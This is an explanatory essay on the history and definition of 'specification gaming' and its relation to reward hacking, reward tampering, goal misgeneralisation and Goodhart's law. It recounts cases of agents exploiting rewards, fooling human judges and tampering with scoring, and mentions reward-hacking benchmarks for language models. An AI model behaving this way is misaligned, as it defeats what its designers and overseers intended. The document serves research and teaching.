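# How Victoria Krakovna's term "specification gaming" entered the vocabulary of AI safety

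## What specification gaming means and where the term came from

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The term is used in AI safety, the study of how AI systems can do harm and how to prevent it. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, made it widely known, first with a list of examples posted on her blog in April 2018 and then with an essay that she and eight DeepMind colleagues published in April 2020. Her biography in *Paradigms of AI alignment*, a Tufts University talk announcement, describes her as "often best known" for the list.

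A DeepMind robotics experiment illustrates specification gaming. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for a finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one, so they added smaller rewards for intermediate steps. In the published version, the arm could earn 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for raising it at least 3 centimetres above the table and 1 for stacking it. They reasoned that a brick at that height must be in the arm's grip. At one point during the design work, however, they had mistakenly measured the height from the brick's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. The bottom face then pointed upwards, high enough to earn the grasping reward while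 the brick lay on the table.

The lead example in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one but flipped the red brick over instead. Their account reads as if the reward rose with the height of the red brick's bottom face, and one reader asked why the arm didn't then put the upturned brick on the blue one for a higher score. Krakovna answered that the arm received a fixed reward once that face was above 3 centimetres. Stacking the brick upside down would have been a harder way to get the same reward.

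The arm learned by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a higher numerical reward. The reward function is the rule that calculates this reward from what the system does. Popov and colleagues wanted the arm to hold a brick in its gripper, but their reward function measured the height of one of the brick's faces. A measurable quantity that stands in for the true goal in this way is called a proxy. The learning itself worked, since the arm found the easiest way to increase its reward, but the reward was a poor measure of what the designers wanted.

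### Names in use before 2018

The most durable of the behaviour's earlier names is "reward hacking". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists it among five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended. The paper's running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up can make a mess in order to clean it. The paper treats harmful side effects as a separate problem, as when the robot knocks over a vase because its objective doesn't cover vases. In reward hacking, the objective has an easy solution that is "valid in some literal sense" but defeats the objective's purpose.

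Amodei and colleagues grouped six different causes under the name. A robot may see only part of the office, so its reward has to rest on imperfect perception. More complicated systems contain more bugs that an agent can exploit. A reward that refers to an abstract concept may need a neural network to recognise the concept, and carefully chosen inputs can fool the network. A designer may reward a quantity that tracks success only until an agent optimises it hard. For example, a robot rewarded for using bleach could pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues file this cause under Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Some objectives reinforce themselves, as when an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type and so makes them more popular. Finally, a physical device has to compute every reward, and a capable enough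 agent could interfere with that device.

Amodei and colleagues thought it more fruitful to look for general causes that make the right objective hard for anyone to choose than to blame each case on one designer's carelessness and write a better objective next time. In 2016 much of their argument rested on thought experiments, but they did have some real examples. In one, a genetic algorithm (a program that breeds and selects candidate designs) was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

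In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, described another real case, in which a boat in a racing game circled for points and never finished the course. The title places the fault in the reward function and doesn't mention the agent. Clark and Amodei wrote that designers often cannot capture exactly what they want an agent to do, and so fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

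Krakovna co-authored *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which used a third name, "reward gaming". The paper presents a set of small test environments, grids of at most ten cells by ten, in which an agent moves one cell at a time. In each environment, the agent receives the reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, while a second function, $R^*$, which the agent never sees, scores what the designers actually want. The paper classes a problem as one of specification when $R \neq R^*$, and as one of robustness when $R = R^*$ and the difficulty lies in meeting the correct objective under awkward conditions. Reward gaming is a specification problem, as are side effects, resistance to being switched off, and behaviour that changes when no supervisor is present.

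In one of the grids, each tomato plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent earns reward for the number of plants that look watered, while $R^*$ counts the plants that are actually watered. An agent that puts a bucket over its head sees no dry plants, so it collects the maximum reward by standing there. Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, across their environments. Both learned to raise the visible reward quite well but did poorly on $R^*$ in the specification problems. Leike and colleagues had expected this, because neither algorithm has a way to pursue a score it cannot observe. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often gaming happens in practice, but it defines the gap between the two functions precisely enough to measure.

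Krakovna had thus helped to write a paper that used both "specification problem" and "reward gaming" five months before her list appeared. "Specification gaming" looks like a combination of the two, though this is an inference from the wording. It is uncertain whether anyone had used the term earlier, so the safe claim is that she popularised it.

### The 2018 list and its definition

In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, posted on 2 April 2018, Krakovna (2018) merged collections of examples by the writer Gwern Branwen and the researchers Catherine Olsson, Joel Lehman and Alex Irpan into one spreadsheet, and added a form for readers to submit more. By her own account, they had done most of the hard work of finding and summarising the cases. She shortened and standardised the summaries and decided whether each case belonged.

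Krakovna's post, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, says that a system games its specification when it generates a solution that "literally satisfies the stated objective" but does not solve the problem as its human designer intended. She included both RL agents that hack a reward function and evolutionary algorithms that game a fitness function. An evolutionary algorithm produces many candidate solutions, scores them with the fitness function, keeps the best, varies them and repeats. No agent receives a reward along the way, so "reward hacking" fits such cases awkwardly, even though Amodei and colleagues had used the evolved radio to illustrate it. In an older case on the list, reported by Robert Feldt in 1998, an evolved program for landing aircraft produced forces too large for the physics simulator to represent. The simulator registered them as close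 to zero and gave the landing a perfect score.

The new name described a phenomenon that was already known. Krakovna's wording is close to that of 2016, and both contrast the letter of the objective with the designer's intent. Her term replaced "reward" with "specification", which is general enough to cover any objective a machine might optimise.

She also called the category "somewhat vague" and said that it refers to behaviours that are clearly hacks, not solutions that are merely suboptimal. For example, a robot arm that drops every second brick is just bad at stacking, while one that flips the brick to collect the grasping reward is exploiting the reward. The definition offers no test for how far a solution may stray from the intent before it counts as a hack, so in practice Krakovna, as the list's curator, has decided what belongs on it.

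The first comment under the post objected that "gaming" and "hack" suggest the AI system knows what the user intends and decides to violate it by sticking to the letter of the objective. The commenter has a point, because in ordinary English a person who games a system understands what the system is for. Nothing in the robot arm's training gave it a representation of its designers' purpose to defy. Krakovna's co-authors had made a similar point about the gridworlds the year before, asking how an agent is supposed to know that the bucket is a cheat when a sprinkler that watered every tomato at once would count as an ingenious solution. Amodei and colleagues had also written that an exploitable bug is, for the agent, simply how the environment works. On this view, the word "gaming" shifts blame from the person who wrote the objective to the machine that followed it, and "faulty reward function"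 is the more accurate label.

The objection does not undermine the definition, which mentions no state of mind. The definition compares what the system produced with what the designer wanted, and both can be established without asking what the system knew. The 2020 essay attributes these behaviours to misspecification of the task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar choice in its advice on AI evaluations. When judging whether a test result is valid, it counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, without trying to settle whether the model understood, or should have understood, that it was breaking an unstated rule. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate and important matter, and that division seems right. The commenter was correct about the word's connotation,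 which can mislead a newcomer about a robot arm, but the connotation does not make the category incoherent.

### The argument of the 2020 post

The DeepMind essay of 21 April 2020 gave the term its usual one-sentence definition, which appears at the head of this section. Krakovna later described the essay as an accessible introduction for machine-learning researchers, especially RL researchers, and said it was not intended to introduce new concepts or a principled breakdown of the problem. It was meant to connect two groups who react differently to the same behaviour.

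"Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity" starts with two examples from outside computing: King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for, and a student who earns marks by copying homework without learning the material. (Unlike the robot arm, the student knows what the teacher wants, so the comparison invites the reading that the commenter had complained about.) It then considers specification gaming from two points of view. A researcher who develops RL algorithms may use Atari games as a benchmark to see whether an algorithm can reach a high score. Reaching it through a loophole hardly matters and may even be a good sign, since the algorithm has found a novel way to meet the objective it was given. Someone who needs Lego bricks stacked will see the same ingenuity as a failure. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that building a system that does what people want requires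 designing both algorithms that achieve high reward and rewards that capture the intended outcome.

Krakovna and her co-authors then argue that correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve. If a specification is slightly wrong, a weak algorithm may never find the intricate solution that exploits the error, and will settle on something near the intended behaviour. A very good algorithm might find it. The people who write specifications therefore have to become more skilled as agents do. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and they word it carefully, with "can" and "might", but they offer no experiment that compares weaker and stronger algorithms on the same flawed objective. They do say that such behaviours are common and point to around 60 collected examples. These examples show variety but cannot give a rate, because nobody has counted the runs in which agents did as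 intended.

The same inventiveness can also be welcome. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Move 37 was as unexpected as the flipped brick, but it helped AlphaGo win, which was what its designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable novelty and admit that they have no objective way to tell them apart. The same vagueness was present in 2018, but they now state it as an open problem.

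The essay then discusses causes. It uses "task specification" broadly, to cover the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the reward function.

Poor reward shaping comes first. Shaping means paying an agent for steps on the way to a goal, as Popov and colleagues did, and it can change which behaviour is optimal. There is a known safeguard. Assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and for every move from $s$ to $s'$ pay a bonus of

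$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Take $\gamma = 1$ for simplicity. The bonuses along any route that returns to its starting point then add up to zero, so going round in circles earns nothing extra. The points in the boat race lacked this property.

A designer can also misdescribe the final outcome. To rule out the flip, a specification for the Lego task would have to require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. These conditions are easy to leave out, even though they are obvious once stated. Designers can instead have people judge the results and train a model of those judgements to supply the reward, since recognising a good outcome is often easier than describing one. But that model can also be wrong, either because it generalises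 poorly or because the agent has learned to fool the people judging it, as one simulated hand did.

Another class of specification gaming exploits bugs in simulators. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. "Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity" attributes such failures to false assumptions about how the environment works, which designers also make about the real world, even though it has no simulator bugs. Someone who sets a system to optimise traffic may assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes. The last cause listed is the mistaken assumption that the agent cannot affect the specification itself. This can lead to reward tampering, which is interference with the mechanism that computes or delivers the reward.

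Later authors have sorted the same material into broader categories. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into flawed reward signals, which require changing what the agent is rewarded for, and poorly constrained environments, which require fixing bugs or enforcing rules that had been left implicit. It acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy, because rewards and environment specify a task together. That is also the best reason for the broad sense of "specification" that Krakovna and colleagues had adopted.

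The 2020 post ends with three challenges: capturing the human concept of a task in a reward function, avoiding or correcting mistaken assumptions about the domain, and preventing reward tampering. One reader asked why solving the first would not be enough. Krakovna replied that the challenges arise at different levels. Even if a reward function expressed the task perfectly on paper, someone would still have to implement it, with correct assumptions about the environment and in a form that the agent could not alter.

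## How the term spread through the press, laboratories, surveys and textbooks

Krakovna's spreadsheet held 30 examples when she posted it in April 2018. By August, the technology magazine Wired had counted more than three dozen. When Krakovna later looked back on the project, readers had contributed 20 cases through her form, bringing the total to 50. DeepMind's April 2020 essay put the number at around 60. The list then almost stopped growing. A copy from 2022 or later has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. Only one involves a language model, which learned to write obscene text after a programming error flipped the sign of its reward.

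### The press and the word "cheat"

Tom Simonite's Wired article "When Bots Teach Themselves to Cheat" appeared in August 2018 and introduced Krakovna as the keeper of a crowdsourced list of AI bugs. Bloggers soon wrote about it. *Don't teach AI to fish* (2018) took its title from Simonite's remark that a learning algorithm taught to fish might drain the lake, and Boing Boing's *There's something eerie about bots that teach themselves to cheat* (2018) adapted his headline.

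A second wave of coverage came in November, after the game developer Jim Crawford shared the list on Twitter. The games site Kotaku published *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating*, and the blog kottke.org published *How AI Agents Cheat*. The headlines in Wired, Boing Boing, Kotaku and kottke.org all used some form of "cheat". Kotaku quoted the term "specification gaming" and part of Krakovna's explanation, but described every example as a reinforcement learning agent hacking its reward function, which was only one of the kinds she had listed. Two of the site's own examples don't fit that description, because evolutionary algorithms produced both the robots that wiggled over walls in the research game NERO and the player that found a million-point bug in Q\*bert. The kottke.org writer never mentioned specification gaming, but did notice that the agents "didn't necessarily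 hack their reward functions" and said they took the easiest path to their goals.

"Cheat" implies deliberate misconduct even more strongly than "gaming" does, so the headlines reinforced the misreading that the first commenter on Krakovna's post had worried about. But the attention helped her by bringing in new submissions.

### Why the list caught on

Krakovna wrote that people used the list far more than she had expected, which she attributed to its being fun, standardised, up to date, comprehensive and collaborative. People shared their favourite cases on Twitter, the common format made each case easy to refer to, and contributors could feel that the list was partly theirs. Creating and maintaining it had taken her only about ten hours. She concluded that outreach about AI safety is more likely to have an impact when people enjoy it and can use it easily. She had no less entertaining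 list to compare it with, but the press coverage fits her explanation, since the articles largely retell favourite cases. Another user valued the list as a source of real cases, because he had previously had to invent examples in conversation and couldn't be sure that anything like them had ever happened.

Krakovna also used the list to answer a common objection to single cases, that the designer can just close the loophole. For any one case, that is usually true. A designer can require the Lego brick to be the right way up, or stop the targets in the boat race from reappearing. But fifty cases need many different repairs, and in each one the designers missed a loophole that looks obvious in hindsight. Anyone who proposes closing loopholes one by one therefore has to explain how designers will find the next one before the system does.

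*AI Finds A Way* describes how Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues trained teams of agents to fight battles in the computer game StarCraft II, rewarding them for damage to the enemy's health or shields. Because one type of enemy can regenerate its shields, the agents learned to spare these enemies, wait for the shields to recover and then damage them again. After the researchers closed this loophole, the agents managed to break the simulator itself.

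Fifty examples are good evidence that designers overlook loopholes, but they cannot show how many loopholes survive testing, because the list contains only failures that somebody noticed, mostly in research projects where they were easy to fix. Rudner and Toner (2021) acknowledge this limit in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They write that the simplest specification problems, such as a robot that exploits a simulator bug, usually become obvious well before anyone deploys the system, and they worry more about errors that emerge slowly or only at large scale.

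### Early use in research and policy

David Manheim was among the first researchers to adopt the term. His paper *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, posted in October 2018 and published in a journal in April 2019, examines failures that arise when several AI systems interact. The abstract lists specification gaming and reward hacking among several related failures, but the keywords include only specification gaming. Manheim also collected seven names that other writers had used for such failures, including "faulty reward functions" and "proxyeconomics", and referred readers to Krakovna's list for cases involving a single agent. He did not explain how specification gaming differs from reward hacking.

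The CSET brief of December 2021 brought the term to readers who may never have heard of a reward function. Rudner and Toner describe specification as conveying to a machine-learning system exactly what its designers want, and they distinguish three levels of it. If someone wants a robot to move a mug without breaking anything, the ideal specification is a full description of that wish. The design specification is the formula the designer actually writes, which might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalise it for being slow. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. Specification gaming occurs when a system achieves the written objective by means "totally disconnected from what the operator wanted".

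Rudner and Toner do not use the phrase "reward hacking" in their text. Their account applies to any objective and even covers animals. They describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish for bringing rubbish to its handler. The dolphin hid the rubbish in a corner and tore off small pieces to earn more fish.

Rudner and Toner's real-world cases are less clear-cut. Amazon developed a tool for rating job applicants and trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired. The tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner accurately call this misspecification, since resemblance to past recruits was a poor proxy for ability. But the tool did what its training data implied rather than finding an odd way round its objective, and few people would call that a hack. Krakovna wanted only clear hacks on her list, and the Amazon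 case shows why that condition matters when people apply the term beyond games and simulators.

### The contrast with goal misgeneralisation

In October 2022, DeepMind researchers gave the term a more technical use by contrasting it with goal misgeneralisation. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) described specification gaming as AI systems "exploiting a poor choice of what they are rewarded for". In goal misgeneralisation, a system trained on a correct specification learns a different goal, which becomes apparent in new situations.

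Their main example is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which varied between episodes. The agent gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then substituted a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this one too and kept losing reward, even though it could observe the losses. The reward function was correct throughout, but training had never separated the goal of visiting the spheres in order from the goal of following the partner, because both earned the same reward.

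The accompanying paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), distinguishes this from ordinary failure. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The agent had also failed in a new situation, but it no longer showed any competence, so this doesn't count as pursuing the wrong goal. The agent that followed the bad partner still skilfully avoided obstacles, but ended up worse off than one that stood still.

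The distinction matters in practice because the two problems need different fixes. In another of the paper's experiments, an agent collected apples in a grid while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In longer tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so gathered fewer apples. Agents trained with the same reward on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved as intended. The brick-flipping arm, by contrast, needed a different reward, because more practice with the old one would only have made it better at flipping.

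This contrast is in some tension with the 2020 essay, in which Krakovna and colleagues counted the choice of training environment as part of the specification. On that broad reading, a training run in which every partner is helpful has a flawed specification, and the sphere agent would be a case of specification gaming. The 2022 contrast holds only if "specification" means the feedback the system receives for its behavior in training.

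Google DeepMind, as the company is now called, later worded the distinction slightly differently in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out its plans for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The document names specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation as the two possible sources of misalignment, and attributes the first to an incorrect specification and the second to an underspecified one. This wording is easier to defend, since the sphere task did leave open which of two goals the agent should learn. However, the document also defines specification gaming as what occurs when the specification "is flawed", whether the flaw is in the reward function or the training data. The term had meant a behaviour in 2020, but the newer definition, read literally, makes it a cause and would cover a faulty objective that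 no system had yet exploited.

### A wider category, a synonym or a second choice

Outside DeepMind, authors had to decide how the term related to "reward hacking", and they have not agreed.

Some texts treat specification gaming as a broader category than reward hacking. The AI safety textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, has a section titled "specification gaming" and reproduces diagrams from the 2020 essay. It calls specification gaming "the general framing" for cases in which an AI system achieves an objective in an unintended way, and treats reward hacking as the form this takes in systems that learn from rewards. A footnote in *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field, likewise calls reward hacking "a kind of specification gaming". Neither text makes much use of the broader category. The textbook section begins by defining reward misspecification, and its subsections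 all deal with rewards. The survey sorts most alignment failures into reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, using "reward hacking" where DeepMind's scheme has "specification gaming".

Other works treat the two names as synonyms. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) compares the problem to American schools that teach to the test, and states that such behaviour "can be called *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*". Two online reference entries, one in a general encyclopedia and the other on a forum for alignment researchers, also treat the names as synonyms but are titled "Reward hacking". In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) put the newer name first and describe it as "sometimes called reward hacking". They then distinguish the two, using "reward hacking" mainly for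 what models learn during training and "deployment-time specification gaming" for what they do afterwards. They acknowledge in a footnote that other authors use "reward hacking" for both. Their public test repository is called "reward-hacking-evals".

Krakovna co-wrote a work in this group, *AI Finds A Way*, which continues the collecting she began in 2018. Its 26 anecdotes represent the work of more than 100 researchers, and 16 of them are new first-hand accounts. The relevant section is headed "Reward Hacking" and gives "specification gaming" as the other name. Because the work has six authors, this is weak evidence of her own preference, but it does show that she can accept the older name in a work she co-wrote.

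A third group uses the term "reward hacking" but draws its examples from the DeepMind essay. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines reward hacking as gaining high reward by exploiting a misspecified reward function, and cites Krakovna and colleagues for agents that exploit bugs. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines it as pursuing an undesirable strategy that scores highly but isn't the intended behaviour. This is very close to the usual definition of specification gaming. The report credits DeepMind researchers with chronicling the early cases, including the boat, the deceptive claw and the sliding walker, but classes them as reward hacking.

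The same pattern appears in recent work on language models. *EvilGenie* (2025), a "reward hacking benchmark" or set of tests for the behaviour, cites the 2020 essay, the spreadsheet and *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*, a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also cites the essay, as does *CheatBench* (2026), which measures "reward gaming", the name Krakovna and her co-authors used in the 2017 gridworlds paper. NIST refers to "reward hacking" and "task loopholes" in its advice to evaluators. The largest of the newer collections, *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad*, has more than three thousand examples from actual use, about fifty times as many as Krakovna's list, and calls them all reward hacking.

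The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reverses the textbook's hierarchy. Its section "Reward hacking" covers one study of specification gaming and another of reward tampering, with the caution that the two studies measure related but distinct phenomena.

The older name probably succeeded in part because developers now train language models with reinforcement learning, so most of the systems that people worry about have a reward function. The evolved circuits and creatures that made "reward" an awkward word in 2018 are now a small part of the subject.

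"Specification gaming" is a standard term in that specialists recognise it, surveys and teaching material define it, and researchers have an accepted source to cite for it. However, "reward hacking" is at least as well established and seems to be the more common choice in recent work on language models. There appears to be no published count of how often each name has been used over time, so any claim about a trend rests on impressions. A simple search for "specification gaming" would overstate its use, because it would pick up every paper that cites the DeepMind essay by its title, including those that use another name for the behaviour.

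## How it relates to reward hacking, reward tampering and Goodhart's law

Part of the disagreement over whether specification gaming is wider than reward hacking comes from Krakovna herself, who defined its boundary differently at different times. In 2018 she counted any RL agent hacking its reward function as specification gaming. When she later looked back on the list, she distinguished reward gaming, where the designer has chosen a bad reward, from reward tampering, where the implementation of the reward contains a mistake or the agent can interfere with it.

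Her example of gaming was the boat race in the computer game CoastRunners. The boat was supposed to finish the course as quickly as possible, but it earned points for hitting green blocks along the way, so it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. The scoring worked as written, but the rule was a poor one. Her example of tampering was the million-point bug in Q\*bert. She described this as gaming the "implementation specification", the program that actually runs, so tampering was still a form of gaming. Taking control of the channel that delivers an agent's reward seemed to her qualitatively different from exploiting a bug, and she noted that no real agent had yet done it.

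The 2020 essay implicitly reclassified the Q\*bert case again, because Krakovna and colleagues treated simulator bugs and tampering as separate problems. They listed both among the challenges in "solving specification gaming", which makes tampering a part of specification gaming.

### What counts as tampering

Krakovna co-wrote *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), which defines tampering more carefully. An agent can tamper with the reward function by changing the program that computes the reward or the feedback that trains it. It can also tamper with the function's input by distorting the information the function receives about the world. In the paper's main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid, and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The grid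 has three rocks and one diamond, so an agent that could make the function reward rocks would get a higher reward without moving any more diamonds into the goal area.

Everitt and colleagues exclude the gaming of a badly designed reward from the definition of reward tampering. In the 2021 revision of their paper, they describe specification gaming and reward hacking as covering unintended reward "for any reason", which makes both terms broader than tampering.

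Input tampering is harder to separate from gaming. The agent that put a bucket over its head in the tomato grid changed what its reward function could detect, so by this definition it tampered, although Leike and colleagues had classified the case as reward gaming. The 2020 essay describes a similar case, an imaginary traffic system that can satisfy its users by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. The nudging alters the users' preferences, which are the specification, but Krakovna and colleagues see no clear distinction between the two.

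The one-sentence definition of specification gaming supports treating reward tampering as a separate problem. The circling boat satisfies its literal specification because it hits the blocks. An agent that writes a huge number into the memory where its score is stored, without hitting any blocks, satisfies the specification only if "specification" means whatever number the machine ends up with. The two problems also need different fixes, since a better points rule would stop the boat from circling but would do nothing about an agent that can write to the score.

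### Goodhart's law and the 2019 mapping

The boat race's relation to Goodhart's law is easier to see with some invented numbers. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps. A boat that races properly earns 20 points from targets and 10 for finishing, while one that circles earns a point at every step. Let the proxy $U$ be the points earned, and let the true objective $U^*$ be 1 for a fast finish and 0 for no finish. Racing then gives $U = 30$ and $U^* = 1$, while circling gives $U = 100$ and $U^* = 0$.

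The economist Charles Goodhart originally made a narrower observation, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal:

- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky noise. If both are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, a case that scores 10 on the proxy has an average true value of only 5.
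- **Extremal.** Optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Wind speed, for example, is related to height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer.
- **Causal.** Someone intervenes in a way that changes the proxy but not the goal, as when a teacher alters grades without teaching anything.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the proxy. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

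In 2019 Krakovna and her DeepMind colleague Ramana Kumar tried to match these effects to a classification of safety problems that DeepMind researchers were already using. It had the three levels that Rudner and Toner later applied to the mug-moving robot: the ideal, design and revealed specifications. Krakovna and Kumar added two more. The model specification comes between the ideal and design specifications and is the best proxy that the chosen formalism can express. The implementation specification comes between the design and revealed specifications and is the code that runs. They then assigned a type of failure to each gap between neighbouring levels.

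They placed regressional effects between the ideal and the model, since even the best available proxy will differ from the goal. Specification gaming, an extremal effect, falls between the model and the design. Tampering, a causal effect, falls between the design and the implementation. Failures of robustness, such as unsafe exploration, fall between the implementation and the behaviour.

The boat race shows why they called gaming extremal. A designer usually chooses $U$ so that the intended behaviour scores best, and among boats that follow the course, it does. A boat that misses three targets scores 27 instead of 30, and one that stops just short of the line scores 20. Every small departure from good racing loses points, so racing is a local maximum of $U$. But the global maximum is circling, which is far from racing and where more points no longer mean more progress. Harmful side effects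 are also extremal in this scheme. If the reward doesn't depend on whether the robot breaks a vase, the intended behaviour is still a global maximum, but so are many bad behaviours.

With tampering, the agent leaves the rule alone and acts on something else that determines the score. Normally $U^*$ influences $U$. Tampering means changing a further variable $W$, such as the reward function's parameters, that also influences $U$:

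$$U^* \rightarrow U \leftarrow W.$$

If the boat could set its score to a million by altering the game's memory, $U$ would rise without any change in $U^*$.

Krakovna and Kumar had doubts about the scheme. They weren't sure that the model specification separates regressional effects from extremal ones, because a poor choice of model can also go wrong systematically at the extremes. They also couldn't assign adversarial effects to a single level, since an adversary can exploit a difference at any level.

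The categories also depend on who counts as the optimiser. The boat's circling is an extremal effect if the RL agent is just the designer's search procedure, but it looks much like breeding cobras if the agent is a separate party responding to an incentive. The boat's behaviour is consistent with both descriptions.

Krakovna later said that she still endorsed the mapping and that writing it had clarified both sets of concepts for her. She had hoped readers would suggest other ways to match them, but so few did that she concluded that connecting different maps of safety problems was less valuable than she had thought. She continued to use the mapping, and in her reply about the 2020 essay's three challenges, she placed the first at the level of the design specification and the other two at the level of the implementation specification.

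### A formal definition of hacking

A more precise account came from outside DeepMind. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a policy according to a proxy could make it worse according to the true reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under reward function $R$. A proxy $U$ and a true reward $U^*$ are hackable if there are two available policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

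$$J_U(\pi) < J_U(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{U^*}(\pi) > J_{U^*}(\pi').$$

Racing and circling are such a pair, because 30 is less than 100 and 1 is more than 0.

Even the paper's name reflects the unsettled vocabulary. The conference proceedings list it as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, but the paper's own title uses "Reward Hacking". One of its diagrams labels proxies "gameable", and the text once uses "specification hacking". The authors may have changed their preferred word late in the process.

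"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" shows that a safe proxy is almost impossible if the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose actions at random. The exceptions are when either the proxy or the true reward is trivial, so that every policy scores the same under it, or when the two are equivalent, so that they rank all policies identically. The abstract overstates the theorem by mentioning only the first exception. It leaves out, for example, a proxy that is always ten times a nontrivial true reward, which is safe because it ranks policies in the same order.

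To see why randomness matters, suppose the designer of the boat race now gives 10 points for finishing and none for targets. Call this new proxy $V$. Suppose also that the boat can finish with a slow lap, which has a true value of 0.5. These numbers are invented too.

| Behaviour | Targets and finish, $U$ | Finish only, $V$ | True objective, $U^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast lap | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| Slow lap | 30 | 10 | 0.5 |
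| Circling | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast lap with probability 0.75, otherwise circling | 47.5 | 7.5 | 0.75 |

$V$ is hackable too, but this shows only when the random mixture in the last row is included. Among the first three behaviours, $V$ gives a fast lap and a slow one the same score, but it never gives the worse of two behaviours a higher score. With the mixture included, $V$ scores the slow lap above the mixture, by 10 to 7.5, while $U^*$ scores the mixture above the slow lap, by 0.75 to 0.5.

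The same method works in general. For any behaviour, there is a mixture of the best and worst policies that equals it on the proxy, and a mixture that equals it on the true reward. If these mixtures differ, the proxy and the true reward disagree about whether the behaviour is better than a mixture halfway between them. For the slow lap, the matching chances of a fast lap are 1 on $V$ and 0.5 on $U^*$, so the halfway mixture has a 0.75 chance of a fast lap. If the two mixtures are the same for every behaviour, the proxy and the true reward rank all behaviours the same way.

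This argument requires a policy that can remember a coin toss made at the start. For policies that respond only to the current state, Skalse and colleagues used a longer proof, which relies on expected reward being linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. The result still holds when only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy are considered, or only nearly deterministic ones.

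*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) confirms the theorem, with both exceptions, by a different argument. If some small change to a policy raises one reward and lowers the other, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two rewards must rank all policies in the same order.

The same paper corrects a second, more encouraging theorem. Skalse and colleagues had stated that, for any finite set of at least two policies that behave differently, there is always a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. This fails when racing and circling are the only options. A proxy that ranks racing first is equivalent to the true reward, one that ranks circling first is hackable, and one that ties them is trivial. The theorem holds only if there are at least three policies whose patterns of visits do not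 all lie on one line. With the slow lap as the third policy, $V$ is a safe proxy of this kind.

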